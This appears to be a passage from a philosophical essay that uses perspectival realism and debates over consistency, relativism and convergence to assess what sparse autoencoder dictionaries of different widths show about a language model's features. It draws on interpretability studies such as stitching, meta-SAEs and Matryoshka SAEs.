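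Massimi (2012), responding to Chakravartty in *Scientific Perspectivism and its foes*, argues that dispositional realists have an account of what exists but often leave open how we are justified in believing in it. If they trust an instrument because a certain property would best explain its success, and believe in the property because the instrument is reliable, their reasoning is epistemic bootstrapping. A driver would reason the same way if she decided that her fuel gauge was accurate because, every time it read "full", she believed the tank was full.

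A researcher does not need to reason in this way to establish the bare indexed claim, because she can train the SAE again. She risks doing so when she infers a feature from the latent, if her only reason for thinking that the latent picks out a feature is that SAEs are good at finding features. Massimi holds that only justification depends on a perspective, so her version of perspectival realism does not need perspectival facts. Ruyant, however, doubts that a view about justification alone is an alternative to standard realism.

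### What the training method contributes

A more direct argument that indexed claims are about the method is that any data, even random noise, are disposed to yield some dictionary. For example, the memorising dictionary, which has one latent for every stored vector, can be built from any distinct vectors of length 1, whether they come from noise or from a network's activations.

This objection is too quick. Everything does something in water, but solubility still tells us something about salt, because sand doesn't dissolve. Similarly, we learn nothing when a set of activations yields a dictionary, but we do learn something when it yields a latent that is active on Arabic script and little else, because most sets of vectors would not yield one. The more serious problem is that a result can look specific to the network when training the dictionary would have produced it anyway.

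Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, proves that some well-known results are of this kind. The paper studies ideal dictionaries, which reach a minimum of the loss without any restriction from the encoder. In such a dictionary, if one latent is active only when another is, the two have the same direction. A latent for "labrador" therefore cannot coexist with one that is active on all dogs.

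A short calculation shows why. Let the "dog" latent have direction $g$, of length 1, and activation $z_g$, and let the "labrador" latent have direction $r$ and activation $z_r$. For any small positive number $\varepsilon$,

$$z_g\,g + z_r\,r = (z_g - \varepsilon z_r)\,g + z_r\,(r + \varepsilon g)$$

The right-hand side gives the same reconstruction but moves a little of the "dog" direction into the "labrador" latent. Activations can't be negative, but the "dog" latent is active on every labrador, so there is always something to subtract. Leaving out the factor $\lambda$, the sparsity penalty changes from

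$$z_g + z_r\|r\| \quad\text{to}\quad z_g - \varepsilon z_r + z_r\|r + \varepsilon g\|$$

This step lowers the loss on every labrador, because $\|r + \varepsilon g\|$ is less than $\|r\| + \varepsilon$ unless $g$ and $r$ point the same way. The loss keeps falling until the "dog" latent is inactive on at least some labradors. The same step fails for "blue" and "square", because a red square has no "blue" activation to subtract from.

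The loss favours splitting a hierarchy even if the network has a feature for dogs in general. Dorrell concludes that the splitting of the broad base64 latent is probably not evidence that networks lack hierarchies. With enough latents, splitting continues until data points share a latent only if they lie in the same direction from the offset. At width 4,096, the activations are disposed to yield three specific base64 latents instead of a general one, but we can infer almost nothing about the network from the absence of the general one.

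The proof depends on penalizing the sum of activations. Peng and colleagues instead limited the number of active latents and found a broad latent alongside specific ones in their widest dictionary.

Dorrell also shows that the loss can turn one quantity into two latents. Suppose a layer stores a text's formality as a number along one direction, and the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 are equally common. If the SAE's constant offset is at 0, one latent can reconstruct all five values, with activations that add up to 10. If the offset is at 2, the SAE needs one latent for values above 2 and another, pointing the opposite way, for values below it. Their activations add up to $2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 2 = 6$, so two latents incur a smaller penalty. A researcher might label them "formal" and "informal" and count two features. But if the values were 0, 0, 0, 3 and 4, the best offset would be 0, and one latent would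 be enough. In general, the best offset for exact reconstruction is the median, so the SAE needs only one latent if more than half of the values are at the minimum.

This explains a puzzling result in Gemma 2, a language model from Google. Sun and colleagues found latents that were active on 10% to 50% of the data and came in pairs with opposite directions. The pairs disappeared in SAEs that allow negative activations.

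Dorrell's experiments also show why an indexed claim should name the text. In an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small's activations on English web pages, about 3,700 latents passed every pairwise test of the theory. On French Wikipedia, some pairs failed. For example, one latent responded to French loan words on the web pages and was rarely active there. On the French text, it was active so widely that it was active whenever a certain grammatical latent was. An SAE trained on the French text would probably have divided the activations differently.

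The encoder also matters, though Dorrell's theory mostly leaves it out. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) examine the region of activation space where each latent is active. With a ReLU encoder, this region is one side of a flat boundary, where $e_i \cdot x + b_i > 0$. A single latent can therefore match a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else. Suppose a network stores the size of an object along one direction, as 1 for small, 2 for medium and 3 for large. A ReLU latent that is active at 2 must also be active at 1 or 3, so no latent can be active on medium objects alone, even if the network treats them specially.

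JumpReLU encoders, which set activations below a threshold to zero, have the same limitation. TopK encoders, like the ones Gao and colleagues used, keep only a fixed number of latents active, those with the largest activations. Because whether a latent is active depends on the others, these encoders can separate some concepts that a flat boundary cannot. But fixing the number of active latents amounts to assuming that every concept needs the same number of dimensions. Hindupur and colleagues cite evidence that some concepts need only one, while the days of the week form a circle, which needs two.

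In tests on artificial data and real activations, each of these types of SAE missed concepts that did not fit its assumptions. A new type, designed to avoid both limitations, found concepts that the others had missed. So two SAEs of the same width may find different concepts, and including the width in the claim doesn't tell us which SAE to trust when only one of them finds a concept.

### What, as opposed to what?

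Perhaps the width is the wrong thing to write into the claim. Chakravartty suggests paying attention to the question a model is used to answer. He starts from the idea that a why-question usually has a hidden contrast. The American bank robber Willie Sutton supposedly said that he robbed banks because that was where the money was. This explains why he robbed banks rather than convenience stores, but not why he robbed banks rather than living honestly, which might have more to do with his childhood. Both answers can be true, and the contrast determines which one somebody is asking for.

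Chakravartty thinks questions about what something is work in the same way. For him, asking what water is means asking what its dispositions are, and the circumstances and purpose of the question determine which ones matter. Water behaves like a continuous medium in some circumstances and not in others, so the answers differ without conflicting.

One such question about a network is how its activations on base64 text differ from those on English. The single latent in the narrow dictionary is a good answer. Another question is how, within base64, its activations on digits differ from those on letters. Only the wider dictionary has latents that answer this. The counts "one" and "three" then belong to answers to different questions, so they don't conflict.

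Naming a contrast is also more precise than naming a width. We can also use the wider dictionary to answer the question about English, if we take its three base64 latents together. A single dictionary can also be fine-grained on some subjects and coarse on others. Templeton and colleagues' widest dictionary had eleven latents for San Francisco but none for many of London's boroughs. We can't tell which distinctions the dictionary captures just from knowing that it had 34 million latents.

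But appealing to contrasts does not make the account perspectival again. Ruyant makes this point with two models of flowing water that Morrison discusses. Euler's model has no viscosity and applies far from solid surfaces, while Prandtl's includes viscosity and applies close to them. If the models describe water in different conditions, any realist can accept both, and the word "perspective" adds nothing. If they describe the same water in the same conditions, and accuracy is objective, they cannot both be accurate. Likewise, a plain realist can accept that a network distinguishes base64 from English and also digits from letters.

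Spehrs (2021), in *Dispositional Realism, Conflicting Models and Contrastive Explanation*, examines how strong Chakravartty's analogy is. One difference is that Sutton's childhood and the money in the banks were obviously compatible before anyone mentioned contrasts, whereas the compatibility of conflicting models is in dispute. Spehrs concludes that Chakravartty needs a more detailed account of dispositions and a theory of explanatory relevance, that is, of which facts matter to an explanation.

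SAEs show why such a theory is needed. Someone could ask what distinguishes the fortieth token of a particular e-mail from the forty-first, and the memorising dictionary could be used to answer very well. Nothing in the form of the question rules it out. For networks, at least, a natural rule is that a contrast matters if the rest of the network treats the two sides differently. This rule excludes distinctions that only the dictionary makes, but we can't tell from a dictionary alone whether a distinction meets it.

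### What an indexed claim still needs

Suppose two networks are identical up to the layer we are studying, but only the first network's later layers treat base64 letters and digits differently. Both networks have the same activations at that layer, and SAE training uses nothing else, so the same settings will produce the same dictionary for both at every width. Every indexed claim about one network's activations is also true of the other's, although only the first network uses the distinction. Indexed claims alone therefore cannot establish a feature, however many widths we try, because they cannot show that the network uses it.

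An indexed claim therefore needs two additions. The first is a reason to think the result would have been different if the activations had lacked the claimed structure. Suppose a wide dictionary would lack a general base64 latent 95% of the time if the network had a general base64 feature, and 99% of the time if it did not. These numbers are invented, but they fit the spirit of Dorrell's theory. A researcher who starts out 50% confident that the feature is absent, and then finds no general latent, should become only about 51% confident. To find out how much a result depends on the network, she can train the dictionary again on activations without the structure, such as scrambled ones or those of a network with random weights.

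The second is an effect on the rest of the network, such as the digit latent's weaker effect on further digits. This would distinguish the two imaginary networks, because the second network does not use the difference between letters and digits. Almost any change to the activations will change the output, so the researcher should predict the effect in advance and check that changes of the same size in random directions do not produce it.

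She does not need the SAE for this test. Once she has the direction as a list of numbers, she can add it to the activations and run the later layers. She then learns how the network responds to that change, and she can state the result without mentioning a width.

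## Checking dictionaries of different widths against each other

Testing directions in this way settles one claim at a time. A perspectival realist who keeps several dictionaries also has to explain how they can all describe the same network when their latents differ. Her main reply is that researchers can translate claims from one dictionary into another, and that these claims do not contradict each other. This is called cross-perspective consistency. If that reply is right, there are no incompatible truths for a relativist to explain.

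### How people in one perspective can assess another

Massimi's view that only justification depends on a perspective builds on the epistemologist Ernest Sosa's distinction between apt and justified belief. A belief is apt if it comes from a method that yields mostly true beliefs in the circumstances. To be justified, it must also fit the believer's epistemic perspective, which includes her beliefs about her instruments and their reliability. A physicist who measures charge with an electrometer, for instance, also needs reasons to think the meter works. Massimi allows many ways of knowing the world, but "only one natural world".

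A researcher's beliefs about SAEs matter in the same way. Suppose she infers from her wide dictionary that the network has no general base64 feature. If she then reads Dorrell's proof about splitting, she loses most of her justification for that conclusion, although neither the network nor the dictionary has changed.

In 2018 Massimi added an account of how people can criticise claims from outside the perspective in which they arose. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she treats each perspective as both a context of use, which sets the standards for its own claims, and a context of assessment, from which people can evaluate the claims of other perspectives. *Two scientific perspectives on nerve signal propagation* lists accuracy, testability and fruitfulness among the standards. A claim must meet them in its original perspective and continue to meet them when people in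 other perspectives bring further evidence.

Different perspectives have to share the same standards. Otherwise, people working within a perspective could certify their own claims by choosing easy standards. But what counts as meeting a standard can vary between perspectives. For example, Newton and a modern particle physicist both value precision, but they would not call the same measurement precise.

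For dictionaries, the shared standards could be that the reconstruction is accurate with few active latents, that a latent's label predicts its activity on new text, and that changing the latent has the expected effect on the output. The accuracy required would depend on the width. An error that is normal for a GPT-2 dictionary with 768 latents would suggest a problem in training for one with 98,304.

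### Three kinds of agreement

The easiest kind of consistency to achieve is agreement between reconstructions. Let two dictionaries reconstruct the same activation vector $x$ as $\hat{x}_1$ and $\hat{x}_2$, with errors $e_1 = \|x - \hat{x}_1\|$ and $e_2 = \|x - \hat{x}_2\|$. The direct route between two points is never longer than a detour through a third, so

$$\|\hat{x}_1 - \hat{x}_2\| \;\leq\; \|\hat{x}_1 - x\| + \|x - \hat{x}_2\| \;=\; e_1 + e_2$$

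If two dictionaries each reconstruct $x$ with an error of at most 10% of its length, their reconstructions can differ by at most 20% of that length, whatever their latents are. Even the memorising dictionary, which has a separate latent for every stored vector, agrees perfectly on those vectors with any other dictionary that reconstructs them exactly. Agreement between reconstructions is therefore evidence of almost nothing beyond their accuracy. Comparing reconstructions is more useful for finding shared errors. If two are much closer to each other than either is to $x$, both dictionaries are missing the same part of the activation.

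Translation between latents requires more. To translate the narrow dictionary's base64 latent into the wider dictionary's three, we would need something like

$$f_{\text{base64}}\,d_{\text{base64}} \;\approx\; f_{\text{letter}}\,d_{\text{letter}} + f_{\text{digit}}\,d_{\text{digit}} + f_{\text{ASCII}}\,d_{\text{ASCII}}$$

on every token, where each $f$ is an activation and each $d$ a direction. Someone with the wider dictionary could then restate any report made with the narrow one. The reverse is impossible, because "base64" does not reveal whether the token is a letter or a digit. It would be too strict to demand translation in both directions, since a wider dictionary would then count as inconsistent just for drawing more distinctions.

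The most demanding kind of consistency is agreement about the effects of interventions. Two researchers with different dictionaries each predict how the same change $v$ to the activation vector will affect the network's output. They can check their predictions by making the change, whereas two reconstructions or sets of labels can agree without this test.

### Adding wide latents to a narrow dictionary

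Leask and colleagues tested how far dictionaries translate into one another by moving latents between them, a method they call stitching. They used their eight GPT-2 dictionaries, all trained on the same 300 million tokens of web text with the same penalty weight. Each dictionary had 35 to 44 active latents on an average token.

For each latent in a wider dictionary, the researchers found the most similar direction in a narrower one. If the cosine similarity was above 0.7, they called the wide latent a reconstruction latent, meaning it represents much the same information as the narrow dictionary. Otherwise they called it a novel latent. They then added the wide latents to the narrow dictionary one at a time and measured the change in its error.

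*Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier report on the experiment by Bussmann and Leask, gives the counts for the two narrowest dictionaries. Of the 1,536 latents in the wider one, 657 were novel, and 628 of these lowered the error when added individually to the narrower dictionary. The other 879 were reconstruction latents, and 598 of these raised the error when added individually, because the narrower dictionary already represented most of what they added. Adding all 657 novel latents together lowered the error by almost 10%.

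A short calculation shows what a lower error means. Let $r = x - \hat{x}$ be what the narrow dictionary leaves out, and add a latent with activation $f$ and direction $d$ of length 1. The squared error changes by

$$\|r - f d\|^2 - \|r\|^2 = f^2 - 2f\,(r \cdot d)$$

This is negative when $r \cdot d > f/2$, so the new latent helps on an input if more than half of its contribution was missing. A novel latent can therefore add something to the narrow dictionary even if that dictionary already captured part of its contribution.

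The calculation may also explain why some of the 281 reconstruction latents lowered the error despite having a close match. Leask and colleagues note that a sparsity penalty on the size of activations makes them too small. An overlapping latent could make up some of the shortfall without adding a new distinction.

Reconstruction latents work better as replacements. Leask and colleagues linked latents in the two dictionaries whenever their similarity was above 0.7 and exchanged whole linked groups. Individual exchanges usually raised the error but almost always reduced the number of active latents. The researchers could move smoothly from 768 latents to 1,536, and in further steps to 12,288, by adding novel latents and then exchanging the linked groups.

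In the dictionary with 1,536 latents, 57% of the latents had a close counterpart in the dictionary with 768. Chance differences in training cannot easily explain why the rest had none, since 94% of latents had a close match in another dictionary of the same width. The wider dictionary therefore translates only partly into the narrower one, and most of what doesn't translate is information the narrower one lacks. This supports the perspectival realist's claim that the narrower dictionary is an incomplete account of the network, not a rival one.

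The exact shares depend on the threshold, which Bussmann and Leask call somewhat arbitrary. They chose 0.7 because it was near the point where adding a latent stopped helping in most cases. Leask and colleagues found that this point was closer to 0.4 for two Gemma 2 dictionaries, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The difference is less troubling because the researchers used similarity to predict the effect on reconstruction error in both models, and the same standard can require different thresholds in different networks.

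### Taking "Einstein" apart

Leask and colleagues also tested whether the latents of a wide dictionary consist of simpler parts. They trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, to reconstruct the 49,152 directions in one of their GPT-2 dictionaries instead of the network's activations. The meta-SAE had 2,304 entries, called meta-latents, about four of which were active for each direction. It explained 55.47% of the variance of the directions.

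One wide latent responds to Albert Einstein. The meta-SAE decomposed its direction into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. It decomposed a rugby latent into meta-latents for sports activities, words beginning with R and references to Ireland, among others. The latent for the Android operating system decomposed into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

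Many of these meta-latents closely matched latents in a narrower, ordinary dictionary, which had 3,072 latents and was trained directly on GPT-2's activations. When the researchers replaced the meta-latents' directions with the closest matches from an ordinary dictionary of similar size and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction got only slightly worse. Many latents in wide dictionaries therefore translate, at least roughly, into combinations of latents in narrower ones.

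To test whether the decompositions made sense, the researchers gave OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini descriptions of the meta-latents for one wide latent and asked it to choose that latent's description from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 random latents, compared with 20% for guessing. But the four wrong options described random latents. "German" and "scientist" are enough to distinguish Einstein from four unrelated topics, so the test shows that the meta-latents are relevant to the latent but doesn't show that together they capture its full meaning.

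The translation probably loses some of what makes the latent specific. Much of the Einstein list also fits Paul Ehrlich, a famous German scientist who studied immunity. A text about Ehrlich might activate the narrow latents for scientists and Germany without activating the wide latent for Einstein. The translation would then capture the latent's direction but not when it is active. Nearly 45% of the variance of the directions also remains unexplained, and it could be noise, further parts, or something that the narrower vocabulary cannot express.

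### The same change, judged from two dictionaries

Latents with similar directions can have different effects on the output. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) compares latents by their directions, when they are active and their effects, and derives bounds on the similarity of effects. Suppose the unit vector $g$ points in the direction that raises some output score fastest. A small step along a unit vector $d$ changes the score in proportion to $g \cdot d$, which can differ substantially between two similar directions.

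Suppose a wide latent has direction $d_1$ with $g \cdot d_1 = 0.5$, an angle of 60 degrees, and a narrow latent has direction $d_2$ with a cosine similarity of 0.7 to $d_1$, an angle of about 46 degrees. The angle between $g$ and $d_2$ could then be anything from 14 to 106 degrees, so $g \cdot d_2$ could be anything from −0.27 to 0.97. Two latents that just pass as a match could therefore push the score in opposite directions. This is unlikely in a space with hundreds of dimensions, since $g \cdot d_2$ would probably be near 0.35 if the part of $d_2$ not shared with $d_1$ were random, but researchers still have to measure the effect.

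*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) proposes a way to measure whether removing a latent affects its matching feature more than other features, using small artificial networks whose features are known. The test activates a single feature, removes the latent that matches it, and compares the drop in that feature's output with the average change in all the others. A ratio near 1 means that the removal affected the target about as much as it affected the other features on average. The paper also reports a bug in its steering code, which at first assumed that a matched latent always points in the same direction as the feature, when it may point in the opposite direction.

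To test their GPT-2 dictionaries, Leask and colleagues trained a probe to recognise each of several classes of text from the activations, then removed up to 50 of the latents most relevant to one class. Ideally, this would damage only the probe for that class. The score for such isolated damage tended to fall as the dictionaries got wider, though not at every step. This does not show that the dictionaries contradict each other. If a wide dictionary spreads a concept over more latents, removing 50 of them takes away less of the concept, so the test did not make the same change to the activations at each width. The test also measures the effect on probes, which may use information that the network ignores.

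Researchers can also create a false disagreement by making the same kind of change at different tokens. A latent is active on many tokens, and researchers often remove it where its activation is highest. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) points out that this token depends on the dictionary. The paper matched latents across two published dictionaries for the same Gemma model and checked how often the usual method would test them at the same token. It then compared their effects at the tokens where each dictionary's latent was most active and at a common token. Almost all of the apparent disagreement about a latent disappeared when the token was the same.

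That is the best evidence here for consistency under intervention, because SAE training doesn't require latents from two dictionaries to have the same effect. But it covers only latents for which the authors found a counterpart in the other dictionary.

Even a single latent can have different effects in different texts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier findings that the effects of steering vary with the input and sometimes go against the intended direction. Claims about a latent's effects, like indexed claims, should therefore specify the kind of text. Two researchers' predictions may differ because they tested different kinds of text.

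A check on the effect of width should change only the width. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) describes such a check on a Llama model. The check replaces dictionaries of about 32,000 latents with dictionaries of about 128,000 and keeps the model, layers, data and intervention the same. Side effects are a good subject for it because two researchers might both predict that strengthening an "Arabic" latent produces more Arabic and still disagree about everything else it changes.

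### Dictionaries inside dictionaries

Instead of comparing separate dictionaries, researchers can train a wide dictionary that contains the narrower ones. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, did this and named the method after Russian nesting dolls. Their main dictionary for Gemma 2 had 65,536 latents. The first 2,048 had to reconstruct the activations on their own, and so did the first 6,144, the first 14,336 and the first 30,720. Apart from an extra term that prevents unused latents, the loss is

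$$L(x) = \sum_{m} \Big\| x - c - \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\,d_i \Big\|^2$$

where $m$ runs over the five widths. A rule that keeps only the largest activations takes the place of the sparsity penalty. The early latents contribute to all five reconstructions, so training pushes them towards general properties. Later latents can specialise without taking over the work of the general ones, because the narrower reconstructions cannot use them.

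In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary dictionary with 300 latents had one that was active on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent was no longer active on "Lily", which now had its own latent. Dorrell describes absorption as splitting in which one category is defined as "none of the others". On this reading, the second latent means "female words other than those with their own latents", which doesn't contradict the first. Someone who compared the two latents only by their labels might conclude that the network treats Lily as female at one width and not at the other. In a nested dictionary, Bussmann and colleagues found a latent for female names without these gaps, alongside separate latents for Lily and Sue.

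They measured absorption in Gemma 2 with a test on the first letters of words. At an average of 40 active latents per token, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the nested dictionary and 0.49 for an ordinary one. The nested dictionary needed one latent per letter on average, while the ordinary one needed three. The nested dictionary was slightly less accurate, explaining 70% of the variance in the activations, compared with 72% for the ordinary one.

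Specific latents in a nested dictionary also do not need to repeat general information. If a general latent for scientists is already active, a latent for Einstein does not need to include that information. In another comparison, a meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance of the directions in an ordinary dictionary, but only 42% in a nested one. The lower figure is better here because it suggests that the latents repeat less information.

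Each latent in the narrowest part of a nested dictionary is also in the widest, with the same direction and activation, so translation between the widths is trivial. The loss guarantees this agreement, and would do so even if the network had no general features, so a perspectival realist can't treat it as proof that different widths find the same features in the network. Nested training also has its own bias, because it rewards general latents that ordinary training tends to split.

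Other results are better evidence, because the loss does not guarantee them. In one experiment, Bussmann and colleagues made artificial data from a tree of known features, in which a child feature appears only with its parent. An ordinary SAE with the right number of latents learned parent latents that switched off when a child was present, whereas a nested one recovered the true features almost exactly. Experiments like this one test the method on a known case, much as a physicist checks an electrometer before trusting its readings. They give researchers a reason to distrust gaps in ordinary dictionaries, but they do not show whether a nested SAE would invent a hierarchy in data that had none.

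The nested dictionary for Gemma 2 also did better at isolated removal, which tests whether removing latents damages only one probe. But Bussmann and colleagues found no clear advantage on models trained to play chess and Othello, where researchers know which properties of the board matter. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that latents in nested dictionaries can still be redundant, composite or hard to interpret.

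Researchers who nest dictionaries also still have to choose widths. Bussmann and colleagues tried three, five and ten nested dictionaries. With three, the reconstructions preserved the network's predictions better, but absorption was worse. With ten, absorption improved slightly, but the predictions and the quality of the explanations got worse. They chose five as a reasonable compromise, so a nested dictionary is still a perspective with its own settings.

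### Latents that cut across one another

So far, translation has mostly meant replacing a broad latent with several specific ones. But Leask and colleagues found latents in the wider dictionary that closely resembled more than one latent in the narrower dictionary. These seem to combine latents from the narrower dictionary, as "blue square" combines a colour and a shape.

A method that relies on finding one close match can miss combinations. If a latent's direction is an equal mixture of two perpendicular directions, its cosine similarity to each is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, which is barely above the threshold. With three perpendicular directions, the similarity is $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58, so the method would class the latent as novel even if the narrow dictionary had latents for all three. Most of the 657 novel latents did lower the error, so such combinations cannot account for most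 of them, but the label "novel" is not reliable for any one latent.

Diagrams of splitting can also make the relations between latents look simpler than they are. When Bussmann and colleagues drew family trees of latents across dictionary widths, some latents in the wider dictionaries had several possible parents. To keep the diagrams readable, the researchers connected each of these latents only to its most similar parent, which they warn hides some of the structure.

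The latents in the narrow dictionary may also be wrong. Shi and colleagues describe hedging, in which a dictionary with too few latents merges features that often occur together because this lowers its reconstruction error. If a narrow latent merges two features this way, a wide dictionary that separates them corrects that latent rather than refining it. The narrowest part of a nested dictionary also has few latents, so it may merge features for the same reason.

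Suppose one dictionary has latents for French and English, and another has latents for formal and informal text. We can't translate either into the other, since knowing that a text is French does not tell us whether it is formal. The two dictionaries still don't conflict, because a network can represent both language and formality. We could translate both into a third dictionary with a latent for each of the four combinations, where "French" would become "formal French or informal French".

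Latents that cut across one another do not in themselves make two dictionaries inconsistent, but they make consistency easier to achieve, because we cannot find a contradiction between claims that we cannot translate into a common vocabulary. A defender of perspectival realism could then call any two dictionaries consistent just because they have nothing in common. To avoid this, she should count untranslatable latents as untested and look for an intervention whose effects both dictionaries can be used to predict. One example is changing a French text to an English one at the same level of formality. A researcher who believes that the network has separate features for language and formality should expect only the language of the output to change.

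### Whose standards?

The consistency reply depends on standards that people in different perspectives share. Ashton argues in *Scientific Perspectives, Feminist Standpoints, and Non-Silly Relativism* that these standards cannot be neutral. She counts a view as epistemic relativism if it meets three conditions: whether a belief is justified depends on a system or practice, there can be more than one such system, and there is no system-independent way to rank them. She argues that Giere's perspectivism meets all three, and that Massimi's account of use and assessment does too, because every assessment takes place in some perspective.

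Ashton calls this relativism "non-silly" because it does not imply that all perspectives are equally good, which would itself be a neutral ranking. People can still rank perspectives from within one of them, and she thinks this is all anybody ever does. Ashton reports that Massimi replied in conversation that her own account allows for scientific progress and so avoids this kind of relativism. Ashton answers that there can be progress without a neutral ranking.

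Ashton seems to be right about whole dictionaries. The nested dictionary for Gemma 2 had less absorption, but the ordinary one reconstructed activations more accurately. Which is better depends on how much a researcher cares about finding general features compared with getting exact activations. There may be no neutral way to combine absorption and reconstruction accuracy into one score.

The argument is harder to extend to the results of interventions. If two researchers add the same vector to the same activations at the same token, they will get the same output from the network. A researcher who predicted more Arabic and got less has failed by any standard that values correct prediction, even if, as Ashton could say, the researchers' practice determines which changes are worth making and how close a prediction has to be.

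Ashton's relativism is about justification, and she accepts that a perspectival realist can hold that there is a single way the world is. Her relativism therefore does not imply that a claim about a network's features can be true for one researcher and false for another. A perspectival realist of Massimi's kind could accept the label "relativist" without accepting any incompatible truths.

*Perspectivism, Concrete and Abstract* instead reserves the term "relativism" for views on which we cannot know what things are like from another perspective without a kind of conversion. At a table, a fork may be on my left and on your right, but the contradiction is harmless because I can easily work out how it looks to you. Moving between dictionaries is at least as easy, since anyone with the activations can run both on the same token. By this test the consistency reply is not relativist. The paper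 raises the opposite risk, that a view allowing so much access between perspectives may collapse into absolutism, on which partial views fit together like a jigsaw puzzle and nothing is true only relative to one of them.

### Consistent and false

Even with neutral standards, consistent claims could all be false. Sosa introduced the idea of an epistemic perspective partly to answer an old objection to the view that beliefs are justified by fitting together. The objection is that for any coherent set of beliefs, there could be an equally coherent set that contradicts it. This is why Massimi also requires that beliefs come from reliable methods. If every SAE has the same blind spot, checking one dictionary against another will not reveal it.

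For example, Bussmann and Leask reported in the discussion of their post that a single weekday latent in their narrowest GPT-2 dictionary becomes separate latents for Monday, Tuesday and so on in the dictionary with 49,152 latents. The single latent's direction is close to the average of the directions for the days. This looks like an ideal translation, in which the broad latent is active on any weekday and each specific latent is active on only one.

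But researchers have found that GPT-2 arranges the days in a circle. In an idealised version, the direction for day $k$ is

$$b_k = g + \rho\,u_k$$

where $g$ is common to all seven days, the $u_k$ are seven evenly spaced points on a circle, and $\rho$ is its radius. The seven $u_k$ add up to zero, so the average of the $b_k$ is exactly $g$, whatever the radius. The narrow latent has the direction $g$ and the wide latents have the directions $b_k$. Nothing in the labels "weekday", "Monday" and "Tuesday" tells us that Monday lies next to Tuesday and Sunday.

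A researcher might conclude from both dictionaries that the network stores the days of the week as seven unrelated items in a category. That conclusion would fit the dictionaries at both levels of detail but be wrong about how the network represents a week. She could discover the mistake from the wide dictionary alone, by comparing the directions of its seven latents instead of their labels.

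## Whether agreement among dictionaries shows that features are real

Dictionaries from one method can share a blind spot, so a perspectival realist also needs her other main reply, the appeal to convergence. If researchers obtain dictionaries in different ways and keep finding the same feature, the agreement may be evidence that the network has that feature.

The rival explanation is that the latent is an artefact, meaning that it results from how researchers trained the dictionary and picks out nothing the network represents and uses. The argument from convergence tries to rule this out:

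1. The dictionaries are independent, so an artefact in one gives little reason to expect the same artefact in another.
2. If a latent were an artefact, other dictionaries would therefore be unlikely to contain a match for it.
3. Other dictionaries do contain a match.
4. So the latent probably picks out something in the network.

Like the no-miracles argument, this one appeals to an unlikely coincidence, but the coincidence is agreement and not success.

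### Microscopes, telescopes and protons

Philosophers used such arguments long before SAEs existed. Ian Hacking argued that if several microscopes work by different physical mechanisms and all show the same tiny structure, we are justified in believing that the structure exists. Markus Eronen calls a thing robust to the extent that scientists can detect, measure, produce or explain it in several independent ways. Giere's notion of overlapping perspectives is similar. He wrote that when an optical telescope and a radio telescope both show a galaxy, that is good evidence that something is there, but he denied that such agreement takes us beyond perspectives altogether.

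Khalili, in *Entity Realism Meets Perspectivism*, gives overlapping perspectives a larger role than Giere did by connecting them with entity realism, the view that we should believe in unobservable things if experimenters can interact with them in many ways. Giere argued in 1988 that protons are real because physicists at a cyclotron in Indiana produced them and fired them at nuclei to study nuclear structure. Khalili treats such uses as one kind of robustness, a broader criterion that also covers galaxies, which nobody can use as tools.

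Chakravartty objects that such agreement turns perspectivism back into ordinary realism. Khalili replies that something several instruments detect goes beyond the perspectives we have combined, but we can never show that it goes beyond all perspectives, because the combined ones may share conditions that nobody has noticed. For example, a latent that recurs in ten SAEs doesn't depend on any one of them, but it could depend on something common to all SAEs. A plain realist could accept this as a reminder that scientists make mistakes, but the reminder is useful here because SAEs have a great deal in common.

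### How much a match is worth

Some invented numbers show why independence matters. Suppose we start with even odds that a latent picks out a real feature, and that a second dictionary contains a match for 90% of real features. If it also contains a match for 10% of artefacts, then finding a match raises the probability that the feature is real to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.90$$

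If the two dictionaries have so much in common that 70% of artefacts recur, the same match raises it only to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.7} \approx 0.56$$

Training more dictionaries may not help. Suppose the loss produces those 70% of artefacts every time, and the same 90% of real features also recur. A latent with a match in a hundred dictionaries then still has a 0.56 probability of being real.

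A missing match can be stronger evidence than a match. With the 70% rate for artefacts, it lowers the probability that a latent is real from 0.5 to 0.25, because real features fail to recur 10% of the time and artefacts 30%. Comparing very similar dictionaries is therefore better for finding bad latents than for confirming good ones, provided that real features usually recur.

The earlier example of coloured shapes shows how a shared loss can make dictionaries agree on the wrong units. The loss is lower when each combination of colour and shape has its own latent, so two well-trained dictionaries with nine latents should match perfectly, and neither would have a latent for "blue".

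The table lists some possible comparisons, roughly from the least independent to the most.

| What the researcher changes | What the dictionaries still share |
|---|---|
| Random starting numbers | Network, text, loss, type of SAE, width |
| Width | Network, text, loss, type of SAE |
| Training text | Network, loss, type of SAE |
| Type of SAE | Network, text, the aim of rebuilding activations from a few directions |
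| Method, for example by using labelled examples | Network, and often the text |
| The network itself | Often the text and the method |

Leask and colleagues found matches by stitching dictionaries of different widths, and these matches belong near the top. Ideally, two dictionaries would share only the network. Comparing different networks answers a somewhat different question, because a network could have a real feature that no other network has.

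### One network, many random starts

Early results were encouraging for realism about features. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues trained two small language models from different random starting numbers, and found that many latents for one model, including the Arabic one, had counterparts for the other that were active on similar text. Leask and colleagues also found a 94% match rate between GPT-2 dictionaries of the same width.

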